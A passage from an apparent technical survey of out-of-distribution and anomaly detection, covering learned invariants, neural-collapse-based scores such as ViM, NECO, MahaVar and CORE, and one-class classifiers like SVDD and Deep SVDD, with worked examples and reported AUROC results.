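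This rule counts flat regularities, but the network is then trained to find curved ones. On the ring, every direction holds half the variance, so the rule gives $K=0$ and the detector has nothing to test. Doorenbos and colleagues set $K=1$ by hand in their two-dimensional example. The choice seems to matter less for image features, where raising the limit from 0.5% to 10% changed the average AUROC by only 0.3 points. One reason may be that the score is the same sum of $g_k^2/e_k$ as in the linear case, which gives little weight to invariants that the training data already violates.

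On images, the non-linear invariants do only slightly better than MahaAD's linear ones, with an average AUROC of 87.2% compared with 86.5%. The gain is much larger on tabular data, so Doorenbos and colleagues infer that the regularities in deep features are already partly linear.

An invertible network can also produce examples that lie off the training surface. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) uses one that takes the class label as an extra input. The method picks improbable points in the network's output space, maps them back through the inverse and turns the results into pictures with an image generator. These pictures then serve as artificial outliers for training a classifier.

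### Zero sets without an invertible network

Invertibility rules out some shapes, including the ring. If the first output were zero all the way around, the second output would have to take a different value at every point on the ring. No continuous function can do this, because it must return to its starting value after one circuit and so takes some values twice. An invertible network on the plane also maps the inside of the ring to the inside of the ring's image. The first output at the centre therefore lies between its lowest and highest values on the ring, and the centre cannot violate the invariant more than the worst training point does. Doorenbos and colleagues' example avoids the problem because its points form a U-shaped arc with two ends.

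Networks that compress data and reconstruct it face the same obstacle. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a circle compressed to a single number. Somewhere on the circle, two neighbouring points must receive very different numbers. However, the circle is easy to describe as the set of points where $F(x) = 1-(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ is zero.

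Ross, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Implicit Manifold Learning for Topology-Aware Density Estimation*, learn such a function directly. Their network $F$ takes $n$ inputs and gives $n-m$ outputs. A theorem of geometry guarantees that its zero set is a smooth manifold of $m$ dimensions if its Jacobian has full rank wherever $F=0$. Full rank means that no output's gradient is zero or a linear combination of the other outputs' gradients. The function above meets this condition, since its gradient has length 2 everywhere on the circle. Its square has the same zero set but fails the condition because its gradient is zero there.

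The network must therefore be zero on the data, non-zero elsewhere and of full rank on the data. The loss has one term for each requirement:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert F(x)\rVert \;-\; \alpha\,\lVert F(x')\rVert \;+\; \beta\,\big(\eta - \lVert v^{\top}J_F(x)\rVert\big)_+^2\Big].$$

In the first term, $x$ is a training point. In the second, $x'$ is a point that the training procedure finds by a random walk drifting towards small values of $\lVert F\rVert$, and the loss is lower when the output there is larger. In the third, $v$ is a random unit vector in the output space, and the loss adds a penalty whenever the slope in that direction falls below $\eta$.

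Ross and colleagues also trained networks on circular data without the last two terms. An ordinary network's output became zero everywhere, so its zero set was the whole plane. An invertible network, whose Jacobian has full rank by construction, didn't learn the circle either, and its slopes shrank towards zero. Full rank is therefore not enough, and the slopes also need a lower limit.

The method requires running a random walk during training and tuning three weights. With images, Ross and colleagues also had to cap the slopes of $F$, which tended to become so steep that training broke down. The dimension $m$ must also be chosen in advance, and for small images of digits and clothing they set it to 16, close to published estimates. The method cannot represent some shapes, such as the Möbius strip, but it can represent many more than a single compress-and-reconstruct network can.

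The method was designed for modelling and generating data, but one example shows how it would behave as a detector. From the locations of recorded floods, the network learned the whole sphere of the Earth, although floods happen only on land. A flood reported in the middle of the Pacific would get an anomaly score of about zero, because it lies on the sphere and the score ignores its distance from recorded floods.

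### Correcting an input and scoring the correction

A network can also define a zero set by what it leaves unchanged. Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, trains a network $f$ that takes an image and returns a corrected image, with the aim that

$$f(x) = x \quad\text{exactly when } x \text{ is normal}.$$

The correction $\Phi(x) = f(x) - x$ is then zero exactly when $x$ is a normal image. It gives one invariant for each colour value in the image, and it also shows where a defect is.

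The trivial solution is a network that copies every input, since its correction is always zero. Bauer prevents this by blending a patch of unrelated texture into normal training images, with varying opacity, and training the network to restore the originals. Copying the input would leave the patch in place and incur a large loss. Returning the same average image every time would fail too, because the loss also covers the undamaged parts.

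The ideal correction changes as few pixels as possible, so it does not always lead to the nearest normal image. If several normal images fit the undamaged part, squared-error training makes the network return their average. On the ring of radius 5, for example, if only the second coordinate of the point (3, 0) is damaged, the original could be (3, 4) or (3, −4). Their average is (3, 0), the damaged point itself, so the correction is zero and the anomaly goes undetected. Bauer expects such ambiguity to matter little in images, because the surroundings usually determine what belongs in a damaged region and any visible change to the defect is enough to detect it.

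Bauer also argues that each pass through the network brings an image closer to the normal ones, so that repeated passes sharpen a blurred correction. The convergence proof assumes that each pass reduces this distance, and Bauer argues only informally that training makes the network do this. Bauer describes the theorems as preliminary.

The method reached an AUROC of 99.9% on MVTec and 98.5% on VisA, another collection of industrial photographs. A conventional network trained only to reproduce normal images reached 63.0% and 54.9%. Several other recent detectors do about as well as Bauer's, so the results support training on damaged images more than they support this theory of it.

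The method needs a set of artificial defects, and the theory assumes that the pasted textures move an image mostly away from the normal ones, not towards another normal image. Backgrounds that vary freely also cause problems, and Bauer had to train a separate network to mask them out for some VisA categories. The method can also miss what Bauer calls logical anomalies, such as a box with an extra part, because each part looks normal in its surroundings and there may be nothing to correct.

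### Searching for short formulas

A person cannot read the regularities these networks learn. In *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection*, Hossain, Katzke and colleagues (2026) instead search for short formulas that equal 1 on normal data. Their method, SYRAN, builds on DEAN, a detector that Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection*.

DEAN trains many small networks to output 1. Klüttermann and colleagues chose 1 because, with a target of 0, training could simply set all the weights in the last layer to zero. They also removed the bias from that layer, which makes a constant output of 1 harder to reach but not impossible. A network that becomes constant anyway does little harm, because its score is the distance between its output and its average output on the training data, which is then zero for every input.

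Formulas need a stronger safeguard, because a search can easily find the number 1 itself, or a disguised version such as $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$. SYRAN therefore compares the training data with random noise, drawing each feature independently and uniformly from its observed range. It minimises

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i |f(x_i)-1|}_{\text{error on the data}} \;+\; \max\Big(0,\ \Delta - \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_j |f(\tilde x_j)-1|}_{\text{error on noise}}\Big) \;+\; \gamma\,\log\big(1+\log(1+c(f))\big),$$

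where $c(f)$ measures the length and complexity of the formula. A constant formula has no error on the data, but it has none on the noise either and so pays the full penalty $\Delta$, which Hossain and colleagues set to 1. The search keeps a population of formulas, alters and recombines them, and retains those with a lower loss.

Hossain and colleagues first gave SYRAN the orbital periods $T$ and distances $a$ of 13 planets and dwarf planets. One formula it found was $(a/T)/(T/a^2)$, which simplifies to $a^3/T^2$, the ratio that is constant under Kepler's third law. With time in years and distance in units of the Earth's orbit, Mars has $a = 1.524$ and $T = 1.881$, which gives 1.00. A body at the same distance with a period of three years would give 0.39 and clearly stand out. In a typical run, about 30% of the formulas were versions of this law.

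Hossain and colleagues then tested SYRAN on 19 tables of measurements, using 50 formulas per table, each with at most two features. The average of the 50 scores ranked slightly behind the best conventional detectors, but the differences were not statistically significant. The best single formula for each table ranked above all the other methods, but this comparison is biased in SYRAN's favor because they picked the formula by its AUROC, which requires knowing the anomalies. They suggest that an expert could choose by reading the formulas, but they did not test this.

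Some of the formulas describe a typical value more than a relation. On a table of Italian wines, the formula $1.0759/(x-11.1282)$, where $x$ is the alcohol content, separated normal from anomalous wines perfectly. It equals 1 when the alcohol content is 12.2, so it mainly checks whether a wine is close to that value. Hossain and colleagues take the perfect score as a reason to doubt the benchmark. The search is also slow. They considered only tables with at most 30 features and dropped two of the 21 candidates because the search did not reliably finish within two hours.

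### Regularities that hold only in the sample

A method with a safeguard against constants can still learn false regularities. If the training points lie in the plane and their second coordinates all differ, a flexible enough $t$ can trace a curve through every point, so that $x_1 - t(x_2)$ is zero on all the training data. The determinant is 1 and both NL-Invs losses are zero, even if the two coordinates are unrelated and the data fills the plane. New normal points will miss the curve, and their scores will be enormous because the score divides by a training error close to zero.

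Linear invariants can fail in this way only when there are few training points relative to the number of features, but a flexible curve can fail this way even with many more points. This may be why NL-Invs trailed MahaAD on MVTec's small training sets in one of its two published set-ups. Overfitting seems less of a problem with the 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class. Doorenbos and colleagues took a network trained on pictures of cars, varied its weights in two arbitrary directions, and found that detection was best where the training loss was lowest.

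SYRAN is less prone to overfitting, because a formula with two features and a few operations cannot fit thousands of unrelated points. If the normal data fills its range as evenly as the noise does, every formula has about the same error on both, and the loss cannot fall much below $\Delta$, so a developer can see that the search has failed. For NL-Invs, a developer can check for overfitting by recomputing the errors $e_k$ on held-out normal data. An invariant whose error is far larger there than on the training data has overfitted the training sample.

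## Subspaces inside a trained classifier

The detectors described so far look for regularities in features that a network usually learned for some other purpose. If the training data has class labels, a developer can use the features of a classifier trained on that data, and this training creates the regularities. As a classifier learns to tell ten kinds of object apart, it moves the images of each kind towards a single point in feature space. Ten points span at most nine dimensions around their centre, however large the space is, so a familiar image should have a small residual outside those dimensions. A large residual suggests that the image belongs to none of the ten kinds.

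### Neural collapse

The last layer of a classifier turns the feature vector $h$ into one number per class, called a logit: $\ell_c = w_c^{\top}h + b_c$, where $w_c$ is the weight vector of class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to give probabilities.

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens when training continues after the classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training data. They called it neural collapse. It has four properties, where $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class $c$ and $\mu$ the mean of all the training vectors:

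1. The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so every training image of a class lands near $\mu_c$.
2. The vectors $\mu_c - \mu$ become equally long, and the angle between any two of them becomes the same. With $C$ classes, its cosine is $-1/(C-1)$.
3. Each weight vector $w_c$ comes to point in the same direction as $\mu_c - \mu$.
4. The classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

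The arrangement in the second property is called a simplex. With three classes, the class means form a triangle and the vectors $\mu_c - \mu$ are 120 degrees apart. With ten classes, the vectors are about 96 degrees apart. If every class has equally many images, $\mu$ is the average of the class means, so the $C$ vectors add up to zero. Each is then minus the sum of the others, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. In a simplex this is the only linear relation among them, so they span exactly $C-1$.

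A CIFAR-10 classifier therefore needs only nine dimensions, which fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's result, and each of the remaining directions gives a soft invariant.

The collapse is rarely complete. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) notes that a simplex for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet needs 999 dimensions, but ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has only 768 features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that collapse often appears on training images but not on test images. New in-distribution images can therefore have larger residuals than the training images.

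### From the residual to virtual-logit matching

The simplest score is the length of the residual. A developer keeps the $d$ largest principal components of the training features, and computes

$$r(h) = \lVert h - Ph\rVert,$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto those components. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score gives all the leftover directions equal weight.

One can also use the span of the class weight vectors $w_c$ as the subspace. Any component of $h$ orthogonal to every $w_c$ leaves the logits unchanged, so no score based on logits can depend on it. The residual measures this component but can miss an image halfway between two classes, whose feature vector may lie entirely inside the subspace.

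Virtual-logit matching (ViM), which Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the two sources. It has four steps:

1. Move the origin to the point $o = -W^{+}b$, where $W$ has the weight vectors as its rows and $W^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse. At this point all the logits are zero, or as close to zero as possible. With $x = h - o$, the logits are simply $Wx$, without constants.
2. Find the principal subspace of the shifted training vectors, measuring their variation from the new origin and not from their mean.
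3. Turn the residual into an extra logit, $\ell_0 = \alpha\, r(x)$. The scaling constant is $\alpha = \sum_i \max_c \ell_c(x_i) \,/\, \sum_i r(x_i)$, summed over training images, which makes the virtual logit as large on average as the highest real one.
4. Apply softmax to all $C+1$ logits. The probability of the virtual class is the anomaly score.

Take a classifier with three features and two classes, whose logits are $h_1 - 1$ and $h_2 - 1$. Both logits are zero at $o = (1, 1, 0)$. Suppose the four training vectors, after the shift, are (6, 0, 0.5), (6, 0, −0.5), (0, 6, 0.5) and (0, 6, −0.5). Nearly all their variation from the new origin lies in the first two coordinates, so these form the principal subspace and the residual is the size of the third coordinate. The highest logit is always 6 and the residual always 0.5, which gives $\alpha = 12$. Now score three new inputs:

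| Feature vector | Shifted vector | Real logits | Residual | Virtual logit | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1, 0.3) | (6, 0, 0.3) | 6, 0 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 8% |
| (7, 1, 1) | (6, 0, 1) | 6, 0 | 1 | 12 | 99.8% |
| (3, 3, 0.3) | (2, 2, 0.3) | 2, 2 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 71% |

The inputs in the top two rows differ only in their residual. Their logits are the same, so the classifier is 99.8% confident about both. The inputs in the top and bottom rows have the same residual but different logits.

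The score's formula also shows how ViM weighs the two sources. If $p$ is the ViM score, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha\, r(x) - \log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

The last term, including the logarithm, is the energy score, a widely used measure of a classifier's confidence. ViM therefore ranks inputs by their scaled residual minus their energy score.

### Measuring the residual as a share

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, use a ratio instead:

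$$\text{NECO}(h) = \frac{\lVert Ph\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

A low NECO ratio indicates an OOD input. The square of the ratio is 1 minus the square of the residual's share of the feature vector's total length, so NECO measures how large the residual is relative to the whole vector. Doubling a feature vector doubles its residual but leaves the ratio unchanged.

Ben Ammar and colleagues base the ratio on a proposed fifth property of neural collapse, that the mean feature vector of OOD images becomes orthogonal to each class mean. It moved towards orthogonality as they trained two networks on CIFAR-10. They prove that if this property and the first two hold, the OOD mean has a ratio of zero. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a low ratio for individual OOD images. If half of the images landed at some point $v$ in the class subspace and half at $-v$, their mean would be zero, but each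 would have a ratio of 1.

For vision transformers, they multiply the ratio by the highest logit. They report these average AUROCs:

| Network and training data | Residual | Energy | ViM | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 90.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| SwinV2, ImageNet | 73.5% | 73.6% | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.2% | 75.8% | 76.9% | 79.4% |

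The residual alone is the weakest score in every row. On ViT-B, the highest logit alone reaches 93.0%, so the ratio adds only about one point. On SwinV2, another transformer, the ratio adds almost four points.

The CIFAR-100 average obscures poor results when the OOD images come from CIFAR-10. The residual scores 46.0%, which is worse than chance, and NECO scores 70.3%, below the 75.4% of the classifier's plain confidence. The two datasets show similar objects, and the features of CIFAR-10 images apparently lie largely inside the subspace of the known classes.

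### Distances to every class

The Mahalanobis distance can also use the labels. For each class it measures

$$d_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training vectors around their own class means. The anomaly score is the smallest of these distances. Because collapse makes the variation around the class means small, even a modest departure from every class can produce a large score.

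This detector did poorly on ImageNet until Müller and Hein proposed Mahalanobis++ in 2025. Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, which brings the data closer to the Gaussian shape that the distance assumes. In Kim and Yoon's tests with three ImageNet classifiers, this step raised the average AUROC from 80.2% to 87.8%, compared with 85.9% for ViM.

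Kim and Yoon's own method, MahaVar, also uses the distances to the other classes. An in-distribution image is close to one class mean and far from all the rest, so its distances vary widely. An OOD image tends to be far from every mean, so its distances vary less. The anomaly score becomes

$$\min_c d_c(h) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c(h)\big].$$

The effect is easy to work out for a perfect simplex and ordinary squared distances. An image at its class mean has squared distance 0 to that mean and $K^2$ to each of the other $C-1$ means, so the variance of these distances is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$. A vector at right angles to the class subspace is equally far from every mean, so the variance is zero. In general, the variance is proportional to the squared length of the vector's projection onto the class subspace. If all vectors have length 1 when measured from the centre of the simplex, the variance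 is proportional to the square of NECO's ratio.

MahaVar raised the average AUROC to 88.6%. The gain over Mahalanobis++ was 1.2 points on each of the two networks with more features than classes, and 0.3 points on ViT-B, which can't form a full simplex. Adding the variance without normalizing the features reached 86.8%, so most of the variance's contribution overlaps with that of normalization. The variance alone reached only 59.9%, which suggests that real features are far from the ideal case. Kim and Yoon used separate OOD images to help choose $\alpha$, although a version without this step did equally well on the one network they report.

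### Removing only the predicted class

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, remove just one direction from the feature vector, the weight vector of the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$h_{\perp} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat y}.$$

They found that for in-distribution images of the same class, the remainder $h_{\perp}$ tends to point in a common direction. CORE stores the average direction $m_c$ for each class and computes the cosine between $h_{\perp}$ and $m_{\hat y}$, the direction for the predicted class. It standardizes this cosine and the energy score using their means and standard deviations on the training data, then adds them. A low sum indicates an OOD input.

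ViM measures the length of the residual, whereas CORE measures the direction of the remainder. CORE's remainder is also much larger than ViM's residual because it still contains the directions of all the other classes.

Across five combinations of network and training data, the cosine alone averaged an AUROC of 81.3%, the energy score 80.6%, and their sum, CORE, 84.9%. Mahalanobis++ averaged 83.6% and ViM 81.6%. Yang, Kim and Bahk gave every method only about 13 training images per ImageNet class, which suits CORE because estimating an average direction takes less data than estimating a covariance matrix. CORE still scored higher than Mahalanobis++ with the full ImageNet training set, at 87.9% against 86.3% over three networks. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, however, CORE scored 77.4%, below the energy score's 79.2%.

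Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute the gain to the two signals coming from perpendicular parts of the feature vector. The signals are only approximately separate in this way, because the energy score uses every logit and the logits of the other classes depend on $h_{\perp}$. In the two cases they plot, the correlations between the signals were 0.30 and 0.40, low enough for each to detect inputs that the other misses.

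### Does tighter collapse help?

All these scores rely on the features of in-distribution images clustering tightly while those of OOD images do not. Training that strengthens this clustering, or collapse, should therefore improve detection, unless it also makes the OOD features cluster. Researchers disagree about what a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues shows. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it as showing that collapsed models detect OOD inputs better, while Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, cite it as evidence that near-collapsed features make detection worse.

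In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), Harun, Gallardo and Kanan tried to control the collapse directly. They divided a network into an encoder and a projector. In the encoder, an extra loss pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour, which weakens the collapse. The projector has two layers whose weights they fixed in the shape of a simplex, which strengthens the collapse. They trained three networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the energy score on eight OOD datasets.

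The first number for each case in the table is the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, so a lower value means tighter collapse. The second is the FPR at 95%, which here is the share of OOD images the detector misses.

| Network | Ordinary training | Encoder | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77; 94.9% | 2.18; 87.6% | 0.39; 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11; 97.4% | 1.76; 86.2% | 0.34; 69.7% |
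| ViT-Tiny | 2.47; 90.2% | 5.77; 90.9% | 2.75; 83.2% |

In each network, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder and misses fewer OOD images, but its features transfer badly to new tasks. A small classifier trained to recognise the OOD datasets' own classes had an error of 66.4% when trained on VGG17's projector features, compared with 41.9% when trained on its encoder features.

The ordinarily trained VGG17 and ResNet-18 are more collapsed than the new encoders but miss more OOD images. The ordinary ViT-Tiny is slightly more collapsed than its new projector and also misses more. Changes other than the degree of collapse must therefore contribute to the new networks' lower miss rates. For example, replacing one standard form of normalization in the encoder with another reduced VGG17's miss rate from 69.5% to 65.1%. The experiment used only the energy score, so it doesn't show how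 tighter collapse affects the residual.

### Classifiers trained in a single domain

The argument that collapse hurts detection comes from classifiers whose training images all look alike. Suppose every image is a microscope picture of colon tissue, and the classes are types of tissue. The shared staining and texture would distinguish these images from a photograph of a street, but they do not help separate one tissue from another. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a representation that keeps only the information needed to predict the labels keeps none about such shared features. Real networks do not compress so completely, so the theorem describes a limiting case.

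They found that the loss can be large. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on colon images and used its highest class probability as the detector. At the threshold that caught 95% of handwritten digits, the detector also flagged 38.2% of ordinary colon images. This false-alarm rate was 96.1% for photographs of textures and averaged 53.0% over eight foreign datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the same kind of detector had a lower false-alarm rate when detecting unseen types of land (41.3%) than when detecting non-satellite images (49.8%).

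The 2026 paper from the same group measures the collapse by the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the variance is spread. In six of eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. The paper argues that out-of-distribution images then also lose the part of their features outside the class subspace, and that distance-based scores fail because there is nothing left to measure.

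Both papers propose a remedy based on DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on a broad collection of images. The 2025 paper adds a filter in front of the usual detector. The filter measures how far a new image is from its 50th nearest training image in DINOv2's feature space, and rejects the image if that distance exceeds that of 99% of the training images.

The 2026 paper instead uses DINOv2 as a teacher during training. It removes the directions that separate the classes from DINOv2's features, and trains the classifier to predict what is left as well as the labels. After training, the developer discards the teacher. The table shows the false-alarm rates at 95% detection for images from foreign domains, with a ResNet-50:

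| Training data | Effective rank per class | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis with teacher | Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.9 | 12.7% | 0.7% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| Food | 1.0 | 52.2% | 35.2% | 62.7% | 2.3% |
| Kidney tissue | 1.1 | 3.7% | 0.9% | 31.6% | 0.4% |
| EuroSAT | 1.2 | 13.7% | 1.8% | 31.3% | 1.5% |
| Garbage | 13.2 | 14.5% | 17.9% | 33.3% | 2.1% |
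| Rocks | 61.6 | 46.5% | 33.9% | 61.8% | 52.5% |

Over all eight datasets in the 2026 paper, the teacher lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average from 22.5% to 15.6%. (The paper's summary table gives a larger drop, from 25.6% to 13.9%.)

The results support the remedies better than they support the explanation that low effective rank causes the failures. If it did, the datasets at the top of the table should have the highest false-alarm rates. But the severely collapsed kidney classifier has the lowest rate with the Mahalanobis distance, while the rock classifier, which has hardly collapsed, has one of the highest. The 2026 paper reports that foreign images still had more of their features outside the class subspace than familiar ones in 28 of 30 training runs on the six collapsed datasets. Some of the signal therefore remains, and the Mahalanobis distance can recover part of it because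 it magnifies low-variance directions. On the kidney images, the highest class probability had a false-alarm rate of 76.7%, compared with 3.7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

Neither remedy removes the need for a detector based on the classifier. DINOv2's own features, scored by the Mahalanobis distance, gave an average false-alarm rate of 1.1% for foreign domains but 81.2% for unseen classes from the same domain. The filter leaves the error on unseen classes almost unchanged. The teacher reduced it from 70.1% to 59.1% for the Mahalanobis detector, which is still high. The filter also rejects about 1% of ordinary images by design, and a few odd training images can weaken it. Outliers in the rock collection, such as a picture of a marble countertop, raised the filter's threshold. Lowering the cut-off from 99% to 98% reduced the false-alarm rate for that collection from 52.5% to 27.9%.

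These results are compatible with those of Harun and colleagues. A classifier needs far more visual cues to tell apart 100 varied ImageNet classes than to tell apart a few kinds of tissue, and when it uses many cues, an out-of-distribution image is likely to disturb some of them even after a strong collapse. An experiment that varied both the strength of the collapse and the diversity of the training data would test this explanation, but neither group ran one.

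### Which scores led on which networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch in three ways, and on a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The training data for each model was CIFAR-10, one of two versions of CIFAR-100, or Tiny ImageNet. They grouped the OOD datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, a model of images and text. They then used rank tests to find the leading scores and any others statistically indistinguishable from them.

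| OOD group | VGG-13 from scratch | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, highest logit | No single family |
| Middle | Closeness to a class mean, distance from the decision boundary, energy | Reconstruction error from a curved version of the principal subspace |
| Far | Closeness to a class mean, distance from the decision boundary, nearest neighbours combined with energy | Residual, ViM and others |

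The residual scores thus did best on the transformers, which had collapsed least. On a measure of the difference between the weight vectors and the class means, where zero means full agreement, the transformers averaged 0.85 to 1.27 across datasets and VGG-13 averaged 0.03 to 0.13. This weakens the argument that neural collapse makes the residual informative. It fits better with the single-domain results. A strong collapse can remove the features that would identify a foreign image, while a fine-tuned transformer may retain some of them from pretraining. The comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, because the transformers and VGG-13 differ in both.

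The link between collapse and the best score was regular enough to be useful within one family of networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model on VGG-13 to predict the leading scores from eight measurements of collapse, then applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. For each classifier, the model shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best of all 22 than the strongest single fixed choice did. Any shortlist has an advantage over a single choice, but the predicted shortlists also did better than random ones of the same size. On fine-tuned transformers and a set of 47 ImageNet models, however, they did about as well as random ones.

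## One-class classifiers: drawing a boundary around the training data

A one-class classifier is trained to find the smallest region that holds most of the training data. Unlike the detectors in the previous section, it needs no class labels. The argument for it is that a detector only has to classify an input as familiar or not. A density model must also learn how much more probable one familiar input is than another, even though this doesn't change how either is classified. With limited data, the simpler task should lead to fewer errors.

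In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues aim to find a "simple" region such that a new point from the training distribution falls outside it with at most a chosen probability ν. A region that covers everything would meet this goal but detect nothing, so Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, also ask that the region include "no superfluous space". The two requirements conflict because a larger region causes fewer false alarms but also accepts more novel inputs.

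### The sphere and the plane

Tax and Duin's method, SVDD, looks for the smallest sphere around the data. With $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of an input, $c$ for the centre and $R$ for the radius, it solves

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The slack variable $\xi_i$ is the amount by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds $R^2$, and it is zero for points inside the sphere. A small ν increases the penalty on slack, so the sphere grows to enclose more points.

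Suppose an engineer has ten readings from a working oven, in degrees above or below the set temperature, of ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±10. With a single feature the sphere is an interval, and by symmetry its centre is 0. Lowering $R^2$ by a small amount $\delta$ takes $\delta$ off the objective but adds a slack penalty of $\delta/(\nu n)$ for each reading outside the interval. Shrinking the interval therefore lowers the objective as long as fewer than $\nu n$ readings are outside. At $\nu = 0.3$ this limit is three, so the interval shrinks past ±10, which leaves two readings outside, and stops at ±4, because shrinking further would leave four outside.

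| ν | Interval | Training readings outside | New reading of 6 | New reading of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±10 | 0% | accepted | accepted |
| 0.3 | ±4 | 20% | flagged | accepted |
| 0.5 | ±3 | 40% | flagged | flagged |

In general, at most a fraction ν of the training points lie outside the sphere, and at least a fraction ν lie on its surface or outside it. An engineer who suspects that a fifth of the readings came from faults could set ν a little above 0.2, and the sphere would leave out the two extreme readings. These bounds apply only to the training points, and new normal inputs can fall outside more often if the sphere fits the sample too closely.

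The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) of Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues uses a plane that separates the data from the origin of the feature space:

$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\top}\phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i\ge 0.$$

An input is novel if $w^{\top}\phi(x)<\rho$. With the usual feature map, the origin is a reasonable stand-in for novel inputs. Both methods need only the dot products between feature vectors, which a function called a kernel computes directly. The Gaussian kernel sets $\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x') = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$, so every feature vector has length 1 and two distant inputs have a dot product near zero. Since $w$ is a weighted sum of training vectors, $w^{\top}\phi(x)$ is also near zero for an input far from all the training data, which puts that input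 on the origin's side of the plane.

With this kernel, the plane and the sphere give the same detector, because both cut a cap from the surface on which all the feature vectors lie. In the original space, the accepted region can have almost any shape. The empty centre of the ring in the earlier example is 5 away from every training point. With γ = 1, its dot product with each of them in feature space is $e^{-25}$, so the detector flags it.

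Kernel methods have two drawbacks for images. They compare all pairs of training points, which means 25 million comparisons for 5,000 images. They also use whatever features the developer supplies, and distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of whether two images have similar content.

### Deep SVDD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the fixed feature map with a neural network $\phi(x;W)$ and trained its weights $W$ to gather the outputs around a fixed point $c$. The soft-boundary version of their method, Deep SVDD, keeps the radius and ν:

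$$\min_{R,\,W}\; R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ \lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2-R^2\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert^2.$$

The last term, weight decay, discourages large weights. Training alternates between adjusting the weights for a few passes over the data and recomputing the radius. The bounds on the share of training points outside the sphere still hold. If nearly all the training data is normal, a simpler loss is enough:

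$$\min_{W}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert^2.$$

The anomaly score is the squared distance $\lVert\phi(x;W)-c\rVert^2$, so each coordinate of $\phi(x;W)-c$ is much like a soft invariant without the condition on the gradient.

Ruff and colleagues first trained the network as half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. They then ran the training data through the network once, took the mean output as $c$ and kept it fixed. Gao, Luo and colleagues tested other choices of $c$ in *Exploring the Optimization Objective of One-Class Classification for Anomaly Detection* (2023). Random vectors and a vector of ones caused no loss of accuracy as long as $c$ was neither zero nor too long. As they lengthened $c$, the outputs for normal and anomalous images pointed in increasingly similar directions,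 and detection got worse. They recommend a random vector of length 1.

In the one-against-the-rest tests, Ruff and colleagues' results average as follows over the ten classes:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| Kernel density estimate | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 89.7% | 59.4% |
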